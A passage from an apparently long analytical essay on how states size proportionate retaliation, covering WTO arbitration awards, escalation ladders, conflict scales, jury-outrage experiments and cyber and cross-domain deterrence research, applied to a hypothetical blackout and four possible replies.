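Although the arbitrators had calculated the injury in several careful steps, nobody had agreed how to calculate the response. The United States asked how Antigua would keep within $21 million, and warned of uncontrolled piracy. Antigua declined to explain. The arbitrators regretted this and noted that rights of this kind are harder to value than a tariff, but they had no power to review which obligations Antigua chose to suspend. If the United States thought Antigua had gone too far, it would have to bring a new case.

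The question has remained theoretical. Jamaica Observer (2025) reported that Antigua had sought a settlement instead of using its right to retaliate, and had received no payment. In 2018 its ambassador to Washington put the accumulated loss at $315 million, or $21 million a year for fifteen years. The ambassador estimated that this was more than a quarter of Antigua's annual output and less than 0.1 per cent of America's. The American side said that Antigua had made "extreme demands" and had turned down repeated offers. *The Antigua-United States*, an analysis by Wohl, a US trade official, suggests that suspending intellectual property rights may give small countries more leverage but may also be difficult and costly to manage.

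### Ecuador's bananas

Ecuador had tried the same approach seven years earlier. The European Communities, as the EU's trade arm was then called, limited banana imports by quota and shared out the import licences on terms that disadvantaged Ecuador's growers and trading firms. In November 1999 Ecuador asked to retaliate by $450 million a year. Its targets included wholesale services, the rights of performers and record producers, industrial designs, and geographical indications, which reserve names such as Champagne for products from a particular place. It proposed to act against all 15 member states except Denmark and the Netherlands.

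According to the WTO's *Dispute Settlement Reports 2000* (2002), Ecuador argued that the damage to its whole economy, including indirect effects, came to $1 billion. The arbitrators would not consider that sum because Ecuador had not included it in its original request. The European Commission records that Ecuador received permission in May 2000 to retaliate by $201.6 million.

The arbitrators explained this figure in a few lines. They assumed that Ecuador's banana exports to Europe would rise to their highest level of the previous decade, that Ecuadorian firms would distribute 60 per cent of those bananas within Europe, and that these firms would hold import licences for 92 per cent of the bananas they distributed. Spamann finds the first assumption plausible, if optimistic, and regards the 60 per cent as a guess. He also points out that the arbitrators took for granted the Europeans would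 get a new waiver for their preferences towards former colonies. They got it more than a year and a half later. Without it, Ecuador's loss might have been much larger.

In the parallel American case, the United States asked for $520 million and received $191.4 million, with no published calculation. Spamann estimates the American loss at zero because firms could buy and sell the licences, so the most efficient traders would have ended up with them whoever received them first. Europe could also lawfully have auctioned the licences and kept the profit. As in Antigua's case, there is no injury when the comparison is with an equally lawful alternative.

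### Whether both sides of the sum measure the same thing

Spamann's more basic objection is that arbitrators measure the injury by the trade that the breach has destroyed, but measure the retaliation by all the trade it covers. He illustrates this with an unlawful 5 per cent tariff on goods worth $10 billion a year. Suppose that $1 billion of this trade disappears and the remaining $9 billion incurs $450 million in duties. Under the arbitrators' method, the injury is $1 billion, so the victim may retaliate against imports worth $1 billion. Even if it taxes those imports so heavily that they stop, it will have matched only the lost trade and recovered nothing for the $450 million. It could not reply with its own 5 per cent tariff on $10 billion of trade, although that looks like the closest match.

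The objection does not apply to a complete ban, which destroys all the trade it covers. But many measures only make trade more expensive, and for those the method allows too little retaliation. The calculations also add together amounts that are not comparable. In the bananas cases, the arbitrators added the profit from import licences to the turnover from distributing fruit, although most turnover goes on costs. The same problem affects retaliation that uses intellectual property, because a firm that loses a sale saves the cost of making the goods, while a firm that loses a royalty saves almost nothing.

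Spamann calls the resulting awards arbitrary and suggests, as a provocation, that arbitrators may just split the difference between the parties. Antigua's award, made the year after his article, does not fit this suggestion, since the midpoint between the two claims was about $1.7 billion.

The best reply is that a limit can be useful even if it is inaccurate. Spamann reports a version of this argument from the economists Warren Schwartz and Alan Sykes, who see the system's main benefit as giving both sides a visible ceiling when the harm is hard to observe. He also concedes that the bananas award may have had diplomatic value. The United States had begun to act against European goods in March 1999, before the arbitrators reported, and it might have ignored a finding that it had lost nothing. A modest sum gave it a reason to stay within the rules. I don't think this reply defends the arithmetic,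 though. It shows that two governments can accept a number as final because they have agreed in advance to let someone else choose it, and A and B have no such agreement.

### Commensurate responses to subsidies and coercion

Some trade cases use a looser standard. In October 2020 a WTO arbitrator allowed the EU to retaliate by $3.99 billion a year over American subsidies to the aircraft maker Boeing. For subsidies of this type, retaliation must be "commensurate with the degree and nature of the adverse effects", which here meant sales that Airbus had lost or risked losing. The wording covers the character of the harm as well as its size, much like the International Law Commission's rule on countermeasures. The next month the EU put extra tariffs of 15 per cent on American aircraft and 25 per cent on other goods. Tariffs at those rates leave some of the trade in place, so American exporters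 lost less in sales than the $3.99 billion the arbitrator had allowed.

The EU set itself a similar ceiling in its Anti-Coercion Instrument, a regulation in force since December 2023. It applies when another country uses or threatens trade or investment measures to force a policy choice on the EU or one of its members. The EU may respond with tariffs, limits on services or investment, exclusion from public contracts, or restrictions on intellectual property rights. Its response may not exceed a level commensurate with the injury, taking into account how serious the coercion is. The EU assesses the injury itself, because no arbitrator sets the amount beforehand.

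During the 2025 tariff dispute, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that the instrument was meant for extraordinary situations and that the EU had not reached that point. On 17 January 2026, Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries, six of them EU members, unless the United States could buy Greenland. French President Emmanuel Macron called for the EU to use the instrument for the first time. Trump withdrew the threat on 21 January.

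This episode shows how poorly a trade calculation measures coercion. No new tariff had taken effect, so the lost trade was zero, yet the demand concerned the territory of a member state's kingdom. A response based on lost trade would have been nothing, while one based on the gravity of the demand would have had no obvious upper limit. The *Air Services* tribunal faced a milder version of this problem when it considered the principle at stake as well as the airlines' losses.

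### Severity scales for acts without a price

Strategists and political scientists have tried to rank hostile acts without converting them into money. The American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn published the best-known ranking in *On Escalation* (1965). It is a ladder of 44 rungs, from an "ostensible crisis" at the bottom to "spasm or insensate war" at the top. Six thresholds divide the rungs into groups, and one of these thresholds separates conventional war from the first use of nuclear weapons.

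Kahn built the ladder by reasoning about how a US-Soviet crisis might develop, rather than by surveying officials or deriving the order from past wars. Some of the placings are debatable. Retorsion seems reasonably placed on rung 7, just below "harassing acts of violence". But a "peaceful" worldwide embargo or blockade is on rung 20, above both a large conventional war on rung 12 and a "barely nuclear" war on rung 15.

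Kahn treated the ladder as a metaphor and did not expect every crisis to follow its rungs in order. The numbers only rank the acts, so rung 20 is not twice as severe as rung 10, and a move from 7 to 8 may matter more than one from 8 to 12. The ladder can help an adviser notice that a proposed response belongs to a more serious group of acts than the injury, but it cannot show that two responses on lower rungs add up to one on a higher rung.

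In *A Conflict-Cooperation Scale for WEIS Events Data* (1992), Joshua Goldstein tried to give events numerical weights that could be added. He used the World Event/Interaction Survey (WEIS), a database that sorts news reports of what governments do to one another into about 60 types. A small panel of international relations scholars rated each type from −10 (most hostile) to +10 (most cooperative), and Goldstein averaged their ratings. A military attack received −10.0, destruction or injury by non-military means −8.7, breaking off diplomatic relations −7.0 and cutting off aid −5.6. Extending military assistance received +8.3.

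Researchers can use the weights to add up a month of events and track whether relations between two countries are getting better or worse. The weights are much less suitable for sizing one response, because a border skirmish that kills one soldier and an invasion that kills thousands can both count as a military attack and score −10.0. Totals can also mislead, since two cuts in aid add up to −11.2 and so appear more hostile than an attack. Such errors may partly cancel out over hundreds of events, but not when a government is choosing a single reply. Researchers who score the behaviour of AI models in simulated crises have borrowed from scales like this one, and their scores have the same limits.

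### Agreement about outrage and disagreement about price

Experiments on punitive damages help to explain why a ranking is easier to agree on than a price. American juries award these damages to punish a defendant, on top of compensation for the victim. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and David Schkade and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recruited 899 jury-eligible people in Texas for *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (1998). The participants read short accounts of cases in which a company had injured someone. Some rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was, others rated how severely it should be punished, and the rest set the damages in dollars.

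People largely agreed about outrage and punishment but disagreed widely about dollars. When the researchers formed imaginary juries of twelve by drawing participants at random, the correlation between one jury and another was roughly 0.9 for punishment ratings and 0.4 for dollar awards. Awards also rose with the size of the company, although outrage did not.

The researchers' explanation is that a dollar scale starts at zero but has no agreed reference point. One person may regard $100,000 as a severe punishment while another starts at $10 million, yet both may think one case is worse than another by about the same proportion. This suggests agreeing on a dollar amount for one case and judging the others against it. Two governments could in theory use a past incident that both considered settled as their reference point. They would first have to agree on how outrageous each act was. That was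 probably much easier for the Texan participants, who came from one county and had no stake in the cases, than it would be for enemies.

Later work found a further problem when the cases are of different kinds. In *Predictably Incoherent Judgments* (2002), Sunstein, Kahneman, Schkade and Ilana Ritov argue that people judge a case by comparing it with others of the same kind. In one experiment, participants considered a child burned when pyjamas caught fire and a bank that had lost $10 million through another bank's dishonesty. When each participant saw only one case, the bank tended to receive the larger award, because its loss seemed serious among financial cases and the burns seemed moderate among injuries to children. When participants saw both cases together, they awarded more to the child.

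The researchers found the same inconsistency in American law. At the time, the maximum fine was $7,000 for a serious breach of worker safety rules and $25,000 for a breach of the law protecting wild birds. Each limit may have looked sensible to the people who wrote it.

The way governments divide up their work makes this mistake more likely. Cyber specialists are likely to compare a blackout with other hacks, and military planners are likely to compare a missile strike with other strikes. Each group could call the act it assessed "moderate", and a minister might then conclude that the two match. Comparing the deaths and damage from both acts would at least expose the inconsistency, though it would not show which of the two judgements was right.

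### Pricing the blackout

If B values each death at $10 million, its injury of two deaths and $120 million comes to $140 million. The missile strike, with ten expected deaths and $5 million of damage, comes to $105 million. The strike is therefore a quarter smaller than the injury in dollars, although it is expected to kill five times as many people.

Which act is larger in dollars depends on the value assigned to a death. If each death is valued at *v* million dollars, the blackout costs 120 + 2*v* million dollars and the strike costs 5 + 10*v* million. The two are equal when *v* is about 14.4, and the strike is larger when *v* is higher.

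| Value of one death | Blackout | Missile strike | Larger act |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $130 million | $55 million | Blackout |
| $10 million | $140 million | $105 million | Blackout |
| $14.4 million | About $149 million | About $149 million | Neither |
| $20 million | $160 million | $205 million | Missile strike |

The crossing point is close to figures that governments use. The US Department of Transportation valued a prevented death at $13.2 million in 2023 when it weighed the costs and benefits of safety rules. An adviser who wanted the strike to look restrained could choose $10 million, and one who opposed it could choose $20 million. Such figures are also designed to measure what people will pay to reduce a small risk to themselves, not what a state owes for killing someone.

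With trade measures, which seem simpler, B can aim at a loss of $120 million, or $140 million if it includes the deaths, but it must still decide whether to measure that loss in sales or profit. If it blocks $120 million of A's exports, A's firms lose that much in sales, but they save the cost of the goods they no longer make and may find other buyers. If their profit margin is 10 per cent and they find no other buyers, they would lose only $12 million in profit. To cost them $120 million in profit, B would have to block $1.2 billion of exports, which A would probably describe as ten times the injury.

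Goldstein's weights give another answer. The missile strike is a military attack, rated −10.0, and the blackout fits best under non-military destruction or injury, rated −8.7. The strike is therefore the more hostile act whatever value B puts on a life, and its rating would be the same if it killed a hundred people instead of ten. Jamming the satellite is even harder to place, because it might score zero in both dollars and deaths however threatening A's generals found it.

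## Choosing what has to match: damage, weapon, target or meaning

If each death is valued at $14.4 million, B's missile strike costs as much as A's blackout, yet few governments would treat the two acts as alike. Comparing costs is enough to judge proportionality only if damage is what has to match, and strategists disagree about that. Some think a government should consider only how much harm each act does. Others think the reply should resemble the offence in its weapon or target, or at least not cross any line the offence didn't cross, because the other side will notice those features as well as the damage.

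### Damage alone

On the effects-based view, only the damage done matters in choosing a response, not the weapon or domain. The political scientists Farrell and Glaser (2017) argue for this view in *The Role of Effects, Saliencies and Norms in U.S. Cyberwar Doctrine* before examining its limits. If an enemy sabotages a dam and floods a valley, the people below suffer the same loss whether the enemy used malware or a bomb. An enemy deciding whether to attack should likewise care much more about how much it could lose than about how it would lose it. During the Cold War, the United States relied partly on tactical nuclear weapons to deter a conventional Soviet land attack. It has also kept the option of nuclear retaliation for a biological attack, partly because it has no biological weapons of its own.

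The US followed the same logic in its cyber strategy at the time, promising to respond to cyberattacks "at a time, in a manner, and in a place of our choosing".

The view does not itself require equal damage. A threat to do far more harm than one has suffered can deter well if the enemy believes it, though very large threats are often hard to believe. A government that wants its response to match must add that aim itself, and can then compare only the amounts of harm.

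Farrell and Glaser argue that if only damage matters, a military strike is often a better answer to a cyberattack than another cyberattack. An enemy can watch missile tests and exercises but sees little of a rival's cyber weapons. A state that tested one on the enemy's systems might reveal the flaw it meant to exploit. The damage from a cyberattack is also harder to predict, because malware can spread to connected computers and one local power failure can set off others. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's nuclear complex, also infected many unrelated computers.

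This matters for matching damage because two responses can have the same average damage and very different outcomes. Suppose a cyberattack on a power grid has a 90 per cent chance of doing no damage and a 10 per cent chance of doing $1.4 billion of damage. Its average is $140 million, which equals B's injury if each death is valued at $10 million, but the attack will never do $140 million of damage. Farrell and Glaser allow that a state may sometimes want such a gamble, since launching an attack it cannot control shows how much risk it is willing to run. That might help when states are testing each other's resolve, but it is little use to a government trying to do as much damage as it suffered.

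In Farrell and Glaser's main example against the effects-based view, a cyberattack stops trading on the New York Stock Exchange for weeks, and the United States replies by bombing the business district of the attacker's capital. The bombing hurts nobody and destroys property worth as much as the American economy lost. Farrell and Glaser expect that the attacker and other states would still see it as a substantial escalation. But if the attacker had used malware to disable an important military system, they think a physical strike on a comparable system would probably not look like escalation, or would at least be ambiguous. They do not know how many people share these intuitions, and a misunderstanding becomes more likely if the two governments involved do not share them.

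### Schelling's shared language and Smoke's thresholds

The American economist Thomas Schelling made the classic case for resemblance in *Arms and Influence* (1966). He described a tendency in conflicts "to make the punishment fit the character of the crime", in a passage quoted in *Deterrence and Escalation in Cross-domain Operations* (Manzo, 2011). A reply of the same character helps the opponent understand the motive and judge what a further offence would bring, and it is unlikely to look like a coincidence. Schelling thought a state might sometimes break the pattern deliberately, for instance to catch an adversary off balance, but the break is noticeable only if both sides know the pattern.

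Schelling used the idea of a focal point to explain how adversaries who cannot negotiate may still settle on limits. He asked students where they would go to meet someone in New York if they had not agreed on a place. They tended to pick Grand Central Station because they expected the other person to think of it too. States can converge in the same way on a limit that is conspicuous enough, such as a river or the difference between two types of weapon.

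Damage alone cannot explain why states treat some weapons as more drastic to use than others. The clearest example is the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. Farrell and Glaser note that the United States can build nuclear weapons that would do less damage than the largest conventional explosives. States would still regard using one as a drastic step, partly because there may be no obvious place to stop escalating afterwards.

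In *War: Controlling Escalation* (1977), Richard Smoke doubted that such lines come in a fixed order. He thought that the escalation ladder in a real conflict was usually distorted, and that leaders who wanted to control escalation had to identify the peculiar features of their own. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) takes from Smoke the idea of a "saliency criterion", a threshold that separates attacks that warrant an escalatory reply from those that do not. An adviser following Smoke would list the thresholds that the original attack crossed and check whether the reply crosses any others.

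A reply can resemble the original attack and still cross a threshold that the attack did not. If a state's warships are attacked abroad and it responds by bombing the enemy's warships in their home harbour, it has matched the target but has also become the first to strike the other's territory. A tariff imposed in response to a blackout does not resemble it, but crosses no new threshold.

### Weighing damage, lines and norms together

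Farrell and Glaser start from the effects-based view and then adjust it. They suggest several lines that states might treat as important in cyber conflict. The table shows how six of them apply to the blackout and the missile strike.

| Possible line | A's blackout | B's missile strike |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber or physical means | Cyber | Physical |
| Physical damage or none | Probably none, since the power came back | A destroyed building |
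| Easily visible or not | Visible in 400,000 homes | Visible |
| Civilian or military target | Civilian | Depends on who runs the building |
| Deaths or none | Two, caused indirectly | Ten, caused directly |
| Temporary or permanent | Temporary | Permanent |

The missile strike crosses at least three lines that the blackout did not. Causing deaths is not one of them, because both acts killed people, although A may well see deaths from a power failure differently from deaths caused by B's missile.

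Farrell and Glaser doubt that the first line in the table matters much by itself, because they would not expect a physical attack on a military system to seem escalatory after a cyberattack on a similar one. They are more confident that deaths matter, and think an attack that kills nobody but does great economic damage may seem less serious than one that kills people but does little economic damage. They conclude that a government should compare the acts one feature at a time instead of converting every kind of harm into dollars and adding up the total, and that it should be cautious about any overall ranking.

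Past behaviour is a poor guide to where the lines are. A government may respond mildly because it thinks nothing important has happened, or because it fears what would follow a stronger response. States also help create the lines through what they say. By reserving the right to answer cyberattacks with force, the United States gives other countries some justification for doing the same. Farrell and Glaser ask whether Washington would have accepted an Iranian attack on American soil as a reasonable response to the physical damage Stuxnet did.

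Norms also constrain the response. A government obeys a norm because it thinks the act is wrong in itself, whereas it avoids crossing a line because of what might happen next. Farrell and Glaser found no cyberattack that the United States would refuse to launch on principle, apart from those that break the ordinary laws of war. They suggested exploring a norm against attacks on critical infrastructure, including power grids. If B accepted that norm and A blacked out B's homes, B could not black out A's cities in return, even though that would be the closest match.

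A military reply to a cyberattack is harder to justify as proportionate if it is judged by the lines it crosses, such as the one between cyber and military force, as well as by the damage it does. The judgement then also depends on whether the other side recognises the same lines.

### When the two sides notice different lines

Vincent Manzo, then an analyst at the US National Defense University, agrees with judging responses by real-world effects, but worries that an adversary may not see how one effect leads to another. During the Cold War, governments broadly accepted that escalation ran from conventional to chemical and biological weapons and then to nuclear ones. They have less experience with attacks on satellites and computer networks, and have no such shared order for them.

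In Manzo's main example, an adversary attacks American reconnaissance satellites and the United States responds by attacking that country's air defences. To replace the lost satellites, the United States would have to send reconnaissance aircraft over the country, and they could not get through safely while the air defences worked. On this reasoning the response is proportionate, because it only restores what the satellites provided. The adversary, however, might see an unprovoked bombing of its homeland in reply to an attack that did no physical damage on Earth. If both governments had discussed the reasoning beforehand, the adversary might still have called the bombing escalatory, but it would have known to expect it.

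He also imagines China dazzling or jamming US satellites during a crisis, and the United States responding with a cyberattack that scrambles China's satellite-tracking data. The response is limited to a system that China is already using against the United States, and it breaks nothing physical. But it extends the conflict into cyberspace. If Chinese officials did not distinguish military networks from those that support domestic security, they might take the response for an attack on the regime.

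Even a reply in kind may not match the original damage. Suppose China destroys an American satellite and the United States destroys a Chinese one. If Chinese forces depend less on satellites, China has lost less. Manzo still thinks governments would find it easiest to agree on whether a reply is proportionate when it is symmetrical, and hardest when it hits a different kind of target in a different domain.

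Manzo notes that planners in the different US services and commands also need similar assumptions. Timing complicates the judgment too, because an attack on a military satellite might be routine during a war but might start one during a crisis.

### Retaliation as a symbol

In *Terrestrial Responses to Space Aggression*, Ron Gurantz (2023) of the US Army War College argues that a response must first make clear what it is responding to. One of his cases is the American missile strike of June 1993 on the Baghdad headquarters of Iraq's intelligence service, which followed a foiled plot to kill former President George H. W. Bush. He notes that Colin Powell, then the senior US military officer, called the building the "closest thing to the provocation". The strike probably did little to reduce Iraq's ability to plan other attacks, and other targets could have imposed the same punishment. But the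 building belonged to the agency behind the plot, which made the purpose of the strike obvious.

Gurantz calls this relationship symbolic, meaning that the reply brings the original act to mind. A retaliating state wants its adversary to see that the strike punishes a particular offence and that the retaliation will go no further if the offences stop. If the adversary sees no connection, it may take the strike for opportunism or the start of a larger campaign, and hit back in what it thinks is self-defence. *Symbolic Communication and Cross-Domain Deterrence* (Gurantz, 2024) argues more generally that states tend to reply in kind because the resemblance communicates their purpose, and that cross-domain threats often lack credibility.

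A state shows most clearly that it is responding to an act by repeating it. After North Korea fired eight missiles into the sea east of the peninsula in 2022, South Korea and the United States fired eight into the same waters. When North Korean drones crossed the border, South Korea flew its own drones into the North.

In August 1964, the United States reported that North Vietnamese torpedo boats had twice attacked its destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin, although the second attack almost certainly never happened. American aircraft then bombed North Vietnamese naval vessels and facilities along the coast. This response used a different weapon, caused many more casualties and destroyed many more targets. Gurantz thinks it still seemed appropriate because it targeted the kind of boats that had carried out the attack. He adds that President Lyndon Johnson may have cared more about the American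 public than about sending Hanoi a message.

The response in Operation Desert Strike in 1996 had the weakest link to the offence. Iraqi forces had attacked Kurds in the north, but the United States bombed air defences in the south because it could not easily reach the north without bases that its allies would not let it use. France objected that the targets had nothing to do with the offence. The operation's commander said that the effects of the weapons mattered less than responding in time. It probably also helped that Iraq had already seen the United States use limited air strikes as punishment.

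These cases show that governments choose targets for reasons other than damage. They are weaker evidence that the method works, because they mostly concern what American leaders meant and reveal little about what leaders in Baghdad or Hanoi understood. Gurantz lists other reasons why a reply may resemble the offence: self-defence often means hitting the source of an attack, advisers tend to recommend options from their own field, and an identical reply is the easiest to keep proportionate.

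Gurantz has better evidence that governments read meaning into acts regardless of what anyone says about them. In February 2008, about a year after China destroyed one of its own satellites in a weapons test, the United States shot down one of its own satellites, explaining that it was out of control and dangerous. Russia, China and many specialists still took the shot as an answer to China's test. Gurantz infers that a government also cannot make an unrelated strike look like retaliation just by announcing that it is.

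### Building a link where none exists

Attacks on satellites are a hard case for Gurantz's approach because the replies with an obvious link to the attack do too little to deter it. The United States depends on satellites more than any other country, so an enemy might willingly trade its own for American ones. Destroying satellites also leaves debris that endangers everyone else's satellites, and an enemy with poor tracking equipment might not be able to tell a limited attack from a general one. The usual alternative is to strike the ground stations that control the enemy's satellites. This still threatens only the enemy's use of space, and it means attacking the enemy's territory and possibly killing people.

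A strike on something the enemy values more, such as a naval base, would hurt enough but would look unrelated. Gurantz therefore proposes that the United States persuade other countries in advance that satellites belong in the same category as certain things on the ground. His model is the phrase "weapons of mass destruction", which led people to group nuclear, chemical and biological weapons together despite their large differences. A term such as "critical military infrastructure" might do the same for satellites and military communications. Another option, following the pattern of Baghdad in 1993, is to hit other assets of whichever agency runs the enemy's satellites.

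He considers three ways to establish the category. Repeated retaliation would set a precedent but would also escalate the conflict, and a negotiated agreement is unrealistic. That leaves a long public campaign of declarations, legal definitions and military exercises. It might fail, because opponents would have good reason to reject the new category as a pretext or pretend not to understand it.

Even a successful campaign would not remove every barrier. Attacks on satellites do not kill anyone directly, so Gurantz thinks it will be very hard to persuade people that such an attack could justify a lethal response. He suspects that responses on the ground may have to remain non-lethal. He considers national territory a weaker barrier because states strike each other's territory fairly often.

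### Equal damage by different weapons

The effects-based view can be tested because it predicts that people will want the same retaliation for attacks that do the same damage, whatever weapon the attacker used.

The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested this in a survey experiment, published in 2019 and summarised earlier on the political science website Good Authority. They recruited almost 1,100 US citizens through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, and had each read about an attack on critical infrastructure in the United States. They varied the weapon (cyber, air or nuclear) and the consequences separately. Schneider's *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence* (2018) sets out nine scenarios for an attack on a power plant, pairing each of the three weapons with economic damage, loss of life or nuclear fallout.

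The weapon made a difference. When the attack killed thousands of Americans, support for retaliatory air strikes was as follows.

| Means of attack | Support for air strikes in return |
|---|---|
| Cyber | 42% |
| Conventional | 55% |
| Nuclear | 62% |

The percentages for single scenarios are imprecise. If the researchers divided the sample evenly among nine scenarios, about 120 people read each one, so each percentage has a margin of error of roughly nine points. The general pattern is more reliable, since Kreps and Schneider found significantly less support for retaliation after cyberattacks than after physical attacks with the same kind of consequences. They also mention crisis war games in which American decision-makers were more likely to ignore a cyberattack, whatever its level, than to respond with military force.

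The reason people respond this way is less clear. Kreps and Schneider suggest that Americans may be unable to imagine a cyberattack that kills thousands, because none has happened. They also point out that the culprit is harder to identify, that deaths from a failed power grid would come days later, and that there are no bombs to see. *Responding to Uncertainty*, a later study of covert attacks, calls the result hard to explain, because other research suggests that cyber and conventional terrorism have similar psychological effects.

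Some of these explanations would be partly consistent with the effects-based view. A participant who doubted that malware could kill thousands was not comparing equal damage, and one who doubted that investigators had found the right culprit had a good reason to hold back. Similarly, a participant who supported a stronger reply to a nuclear attack might have been counting damage from further attacks, since a country that has used one nuclear weapon may use more. The experiment shows that people do not support equal retaliation for attacks described as equally damaging, but it does not show that they care about the weapon for its own sake.

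### Crewed and uncrewed aircraft

Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, studied whether officers respond more mildly to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams and gave each team half an hour to plan a response for a senior commander. In the scenario, the fictional state of Katunia uses a surface-to-air missile to shoot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of an American ally. Four teams were told that the aircraft was an MQ-1 Predator drone, and the other three were told that it was an MC-12 with four crew, all of whom died. The scenarios were otherwise identical.

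All three crewed-aircraft teams recommended a military strike, and none of the four drone teams did. If three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes whatever Katunia shot down, there was a 1 in 35 chance that random assignment would put exactly those three in the crewed group. Lin-Greenberg considers the sample too small for statistical inference and relies more on what the players said.

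Teams that lost a drone joked about it, and one player asked where to bury the survivors. They still thought doing nothing would invite further attacks, so they proposed diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force. Most thought a strike was too likely to cause escalation. Teams that lost a crew were angrier, and two planned to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies.

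The crewed-aircraft teams generally chose targets that they thought would keep Katunian casualties low, such as military hangars. They did not try to cause an equal number of deaths. One team debated destroying a whole group of missile sites, positioning forces without firing, or hitting a single missile site, and chose the last as a tit-for-tat. The players seem to have thought that four deaths called for some kind of attack, which they then limited by their choice of target. That fits Smoke's thresholds and Gurantz's symbols better than it fits a comparison of damage.

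The games do not hold damage constant, because four people die in one version and none in the other. Lin-Greenberg's follow-up survey of 158 US military officers comes closer to doing so. Lin-Greenberg told some officers that the enemy had shot down a drone and others that it had shot down a crewed aircraft whose pilot was killed, captured or rescued. The officers then chose from five responses, ranging from no action to an air strike on the missile site responsible. On average, they chose a more escalatory response to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

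When the pilot is rescued, the human loss is nearly the same in both versions, although an officer could reasonably give some weight to the risk to the pilot's life. The aircraft may also differ in value. An MC-12 costs about $17 million and a Predator just over $4 million, but the crewed-aircraft teams in the games talked about the crew and never mentioned the price.

Another of Lin-Greenberg's war games suggests that restraint after drone losses also has a drawback, because leaders may be more willing to shoot down a rival's drones if they expect little retaliation. *The Remote Revolution*, Boston University's report of a talk on his later book, adds that drones make leaders more willing to start confrontations.

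Hypothetical choices like these can show which features people notice when they choose a reply, and a discussion among officers can show their reasons, but neither can be used to predict what a government would do. The low stakes may make players bolder than they would be in a real crisis. The participants in both surveys and in the games about a lost aircraft were also all on the American side, answering an attack on it. None had to judge, as the target of a reply, whether it matched what their own side had done, and Schelling's and Gurantz's arguments depend on that judgement.

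### Combining several instruments

Two policy papers from 2026 treat choosing a single matching act as too narrow an approach. *Beyond ‘Cyber’ in Deterrence*, published in September by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, advises NATO and EU governments to plan cyber and non-cyber responses together, with one national body comparing all the available tools and choosing among them. It also recommends that governments state publicly which cyber activity is unacceptable, coordinate those thresholds with allies and prepare responses in advance. It calls for more economic tools, including sanctions and conditions on market access, and for campaigns designed for a particular adversary.

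The Council on Foreign Relations' *Gray Zone Attacks Against U.S. Allies and Partners* (2026) covers deniable violence such as sabotage, arson and the cutting of undersea cables. It offers four strategies: monitoring, containing the damage, deterring and responding, and trying to change the situation fundamentally. It recommends using economic measures, law enforcement and information operations first, and warns against treating military action and inaction as the only options. It also stresses agreeing on procedures early. In 2023, a Chinese-flagged ship implicated in severing the Balticconnector gas pipeline between Estonia and Finland reached Russian waters before the authorities acted. They had enough ships to stop it but had not agreed on a response.

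If a government published its thresholds for cyberattacks and the responses it had prepared, an adversary would know in advance which response was connected to which attack. That would achieve some of what Gurantz proposes for satellites. But a government that makes specific threats stakes its reputation on carrying them out, as Farrell and Glaser note. A vaguer warning also leaves the adversary with a wider range of responses to worry about.

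Combining instruments also makes the size of a response harder to judge. If B expels diplomats, imposes tariffs and jams a satellite, it may regard each step as modest. A could add the steps together, or judge the package by its most alarming part. B would have to compare the whole package, not just each department's contribution, with the injury it suffered.

### Ranking the replies to the blackout

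The table ranks B's four options from 1, the closest match, to 4. The middle rankings are debatable. The fourth column uses Farrell and Glaser's approach, which starts from damage and then considers lines and norms. It assumes that B accepts a norm against attacking power grids.

| Option | Damage | Weapon | Thresholds | Damage, lines and norms | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (i) Cyberattack on A's power grid | 3 | 1 | 1 | Ruled out | 1 |
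| (ii) Missile strike on the hackers' building | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| (iii) Trade measures costing A $120 million | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| (iv) Jamming a military satellite | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

When damage has to match, the ranking depends on the value assigned to a death. At $10 million, B's injury is $140 million, so the trade measures fall $20 million short and the missile strike $35 million short. The strike becomes the closer match if a death is valued at between $11.5 million and about $19.2 million, a range that includes the US Department of Transportation's figure of $13.2 million. A government that strictly followed the effects-based view and kept the trade measures at $120 million could therefore prefer the strike, which would kill ten people. The grid attack comes third because B cannot be confident of its effects, and jamming the satellite might do no measurable damage.

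The grid attack is the closest match by weapon. It is also the closest by thresholds, because A has already crossed every line B would cross. Jamming ranks second by weapon because it also interrupts a service without explosives, but it brings military equipment and a new domain into the dispute. The missile strike ranks last on both measures. Trade measures rank second by thresholds because they stay below the lines A crossed, though this might make them look weak.

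The order changes again when the response has to match in meaning. A blackout in return for a blackout needs no explanation, provided A realises that B caused it. A might instead blame a faulty substation. Schneider reports that war games have produced no evidence that cyber operations are effective signals, partly because people struggle to connect the action with its effect. The meaning of a missile strike on the hackers' own building would be clear because, as in the Baghdad strike of 1993, the target is linked to the original attack. The satellite has no visible connection with the blackout, so A could easily mistake the jamming for preparation for war.

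B can make the meaning of its trade measures clearer by imposing them within days and aiming them at A's exports of transformers and other grid equipment. It could also have warned beforehand that it would answer attacks on its power supply this way. Without that warning, A might mistake a tariff on transformers for ordinary protection of B's manufacturers.

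## Correcting for how each side sees its own losses

B's government ranked the four options using only its own estimates. A will make its own estimates of what its hackers did and what B does in return, and will use them to decide whether the two sides are even. The perception gap is the difference between how large a blow seems to the side that strikes it and how large it seems to the side that receives it. If both governments try to match the blows they receive but underrate the ones they strike, each reply will be somewhat larger than the last, and each government will think that only the other is escalating.

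### Returning the force one has felt

Shergill, Bays and colleagues (2003), in *Two Eyes for an Eye*, produced this pattern in a laboratory. Six pairs of volunteers pressed on each other's left index finger, which rested in a mould under a force sensor. A motor began each trial by pressing on one person's finger at 0.25 newtons, about the weight of a letter. That person then pressed on the other's finger for three seconds, trying to apply the same force, and the two continued taking turns. Neither knew what the researchers had told the other to do.

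The force rose in all six pairs, by an average of 3.2 newtons over eight turns, or 38 per cent a turn. So people who were trying to match each other ended up pressing more than ten times as hard as the motor had.

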